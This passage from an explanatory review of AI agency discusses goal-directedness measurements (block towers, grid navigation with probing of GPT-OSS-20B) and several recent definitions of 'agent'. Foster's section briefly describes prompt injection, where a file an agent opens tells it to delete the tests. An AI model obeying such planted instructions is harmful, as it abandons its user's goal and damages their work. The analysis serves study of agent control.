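A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model is given up to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. For a 10-centimetre block, a single reading is typically wrong by about a centimetre, and averaging 25 readings reduces the typical error to about two millimetres.

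To find out what a model is capable of, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers by adding such errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that look tallest. Suppose that these simulated towers average 17.4 centimetres, random towers average 15, and the model's real towers average 16.6. Its score is

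(16.6 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.67

so it used about two-thirds of the advantage that its measuring ability could have given it.

In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or do so while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

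Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got one reading of 11.32 centimetres, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements, decided to proceed "for now", and built a poor arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the results don't rule out that they did.

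A low score can have causes other than laziness. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text of the larger tasks did not cause the decline, but they acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. A model that measured each block once might then be pursuing two goals rather than one half-heartedly. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability.

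The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks and, with some exceptions, on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is limited to one simulated world and to models that are now old. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's responses.

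The score also can't show that a system has a goal, because the researchers choose a goal and measure how fully the system uses its abilities to achieve it. A thermostat would get a score of 1 for keeping a room near its set temperature, because it has only one ability and always uses it.

### A model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an examination of a language model's internal activity. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time towards a goal in square grids. The model could see the whole grid as text. The grids measured 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

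The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent in open grids to 66.6 percent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model responded to the problem and not to accidental features of the layout.

The researchers also added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, so it handled an instrumental goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of its few non-optimal moves, 75 percent went towards the key.

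In another version, two equally good routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would presumably have done so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key and 75.5 percent without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, that difference is smaller than its standard error of about six points, so it may be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the model was drawn to the key. The researchers suggest that it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the instruction to reach the goal was only one influence on its behaviour, as with the models that stopped measuring too early.

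The researchers also trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It correctly identified about 70 percent of the squares and usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures reflect a poor representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

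This is a reasonable use of the idea that an agent acts on its beliefs, but the figure is hard to interpret. In an open area, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to its goal, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall: 87 percent were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the reconstructed map. The reconstructed map did better when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

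A third network predicted the model's next moves from its internal activity. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 percent afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak comparison, because good routes often repeat the same move, but the result suggests that the model had at least a rough plan.

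None of this establishes that the model uses the map or the plan. When the researchers altered its internal activity to represent a different position, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Finding information about a goal inside a model is therefore not yet evidence that the information guides the model's actions. Still, the results count against Rajcic and Søgaard's suggestion that goals leave no recognisable trace inside a network, since some changes to this network's internal activity did change its choices.

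### Weights, transcripts and notes

Language-model systems can improve in three ways, which people often confuse. Training changes the model's weights. Information in the transcript can change what the model does for the rest of a task, without changing the weights. The system can also write notes in a file and read them during later tasks. By Mitchell's definition, a program learns if its performance at some task improves with experience, so each of the three could count as learning.

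Weight updates most easily meet the definition of learning as measurable improvement at a task through experience. For a text predictor, the experience is a collection of documents, the task is predicting the next token, and the measure is accuracy on documents it hasn't seen. This holds only if the system being judged includes the training procedure. A finished model, like a finished image classifier, no longer learns. If a developer replaces an agent's model with a better one, the agent performs better but hasn't learned anything, just as Samuel's checkers program played better on a faster computer.

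Learning within a context is easy to test. Suppose a tester invents a code in which every word loses its first letter and gains a new ending, then asks a model to encode 100 new words. The model gets none right with no examples in the transcript, 60 with five examples, and 90 with twenty. Its performance improves with experience and the improvement extends to new words, so this meets both Mitchell's definition and the stricter one that requires generalisation. The improvement is lost when the transcript is removed, but the definition sets no minimum duration.

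One could object that the examples only tell the model which task the tester wants. This would be a good objection if the code appeared often in the training documents, because the model might already have been able to use it. An invented rule reduces that problem, though the model may still be combining operations it learned earlier. The objection also applies to people, since someone who learns a card game in ten minutes relies on a lot they already know about cards.

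In the bug-fixing task, the agent could write a note such as "the standard test command doesn't work here, use the other one". This would save time in later tasks on the same program, so performance would improve with experience, but the note is no more general than an updated address in a database. A more general note, such as "before fixing a fault, look for code that works around it", could help with programs the agent has never seen. Although the note itself doesn't generalise, the agent as a whole might, because the model can apply the advice to new cases. A tester can check this by running the same model on the same new tasks, both with the notes and with an empty file.

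Whether the agent has learned still depends on where its boundary is drawn. If the notes file is outside, the agent has changed only its environment. Putting the file inside seems more natural when only the agent reads and writes it, though not everyone will agree, as the dispute over Otto's notebook shows.

### Recent definitions and their purposes

Foster's October 2026 paper offers a definition for computer scientists who have to build and control these systems. He thinks agentic systems are persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and operate in open environments. Each property is old, but he thinks their combination in one general-purpose system is new. He defines an agent by four parts: a goal specification (G), a policy generator (Π), a memory (M), and an interface to an environment (E).

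The policy generator is the main difference between this definition and earlier ones. Foster summarizes it as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A program that restores a group of servers to a required state is not an agent, because it follows corrective steps that a developer wrote in advance. The thermostat would fail for the same reason. A stateless language model also fails, because it has no memory and pursues no goal across interactions. The bug-fixing agent passes, because nobody had written the steps for that fault in advance.

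Foster anticipates the objection that the model is a fixed function while it runs. In the textbook's terms, the bug-fixing agent's mapping from percept histories to action probabilities is as fixed as the vacuum cleaner's rule, only much larger. He replies that the test is whether designers had to list the relevant behaviours or supply a model of the task. Planning programs have also produced new plans for decades, including one aboard a spacecraft about 25 years ago, but engineers first had to specify every action and its effects. A language-model agent has to work out what a tool does while using it.

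This is a difference in generality, but less obviously a difference in agency. A swimming bacterium has a narrow, inherited way of responding to sugar, so it probably fails Foster's definition too. He says the definition is deliberately restrictive, to identify systems that need new kinds of control. In one of his examples, a language-model agent reads its instructions and its observations as the same kind of text, so a file it opens could contain an instruction to delete the tests. If the agent follows that instruction, a percept has replaced its goal, which can't happen to a thermostat whatever temperature it measures.

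*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) is concerned with communication between researchers, companies and policymakers. Wooldridge and Jennings had warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent cites two papers from one conference, one using the word for a group of language models making medical decisions and the other for programs that learned games such as hide and seek. Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and maintain some representation of its environment between interactions.

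Simple chatbots fail all three, according to Bent. Language models with tools are an edge case, and the result depends on the details of the system. This is sensible because a search tool and a file-editing tool have very different effects. Systems that meet the minimum then receive a level on each of five dimensions. A language-model assistant that manages someone's calendar and travel gets the middle level for environmental interaction, goals, coherence over time and autonomy, but the lowest for learning.

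These requirements would make conversations about commercial products clearer, but some of the lines seem arbitrary. A chatbot that persuades someone to sell their house has had a lasting effect, even though a person made the sale. Bent also requires an agent's goals to adapt to its environment, yet rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as meeting the minimum, although it has a single cleaning objective and doesn't improve with experience.

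In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want regulators to limit agency and to measure it separately from intelligence. They propose three dimensions of agency. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without human oversight. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by changing its strategy when it meets obstacles. The bug-fixing agent would score high on goal persistence for tracing the invoice error, and on independent operation for never asking the programmer a question.

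They suggest reading each dimension from a model's internal activity and adjusting it with a slider, which would add a suitable pattern to that activity at selected layers. The paper reports no experiments. The grid-world results give some reason for caution, because Arghal and colleagues could read information from single layers but couldn't change the model's behaviour by altering single layers at the same places in the text. That was a preliminary experiment on a different property, so it doesn't show that the sliders would fail.

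These dimensions are also probably not independent of intelligence. A system that can't think of a second strategy can't score highly on goal persistence, however committed it is to its goal. Everitt and colleagues' method of comparing performance with ability might help distinguish a model that gives up early from one that can't think of anything else to try.

### Verdicts

In the table, "language-model agent" means a system like the one that fixed the shop's program, whose training included reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. The chatbot has no tools and keeps nothing between conversations. Butlin and Dung state the verdicts on text predictors, Foster states the one on stateless models, and Bent states the one on simple chatbots. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

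| Account of agency | Text predictor | Chatbot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, broad definition | Agent, if reading text counts as sensing | Agent | Agent |
| *What Is AI?*, longer list | Falls short: pursues no goals over time | Falls short: waits for each message | Comes close, but creates only sub-goals |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Not an agent: takes no initiative | Doubtful: mostly responds | Agent, if unprompted steps count as initiative |
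| Franklin and Graesser | Not an agent: no agenda | Doubtful: stops after each reply | Agent while its loop runs |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent: training ignores the effects of outputs | Doubtful | Agent, if it changes its actions when their effects change |
| Butlin | Not an agent | Depends on its training and on what counts as one action | Agent |
| Dung | Agent, but without autonomy or efficacy | Agent, but without autonomy or efficacy | Agent, with some autonomy, efficacy and planning |
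| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent: its activity doesn't maintain it |
| Standard theory of action | Not an agent, unless it has beliefs and desires | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Foster | Not an agent | Not an agent: no lasting memory or goals | Agent |
| Bent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent, if its tools have lasting effects and it keeps track of its environment |
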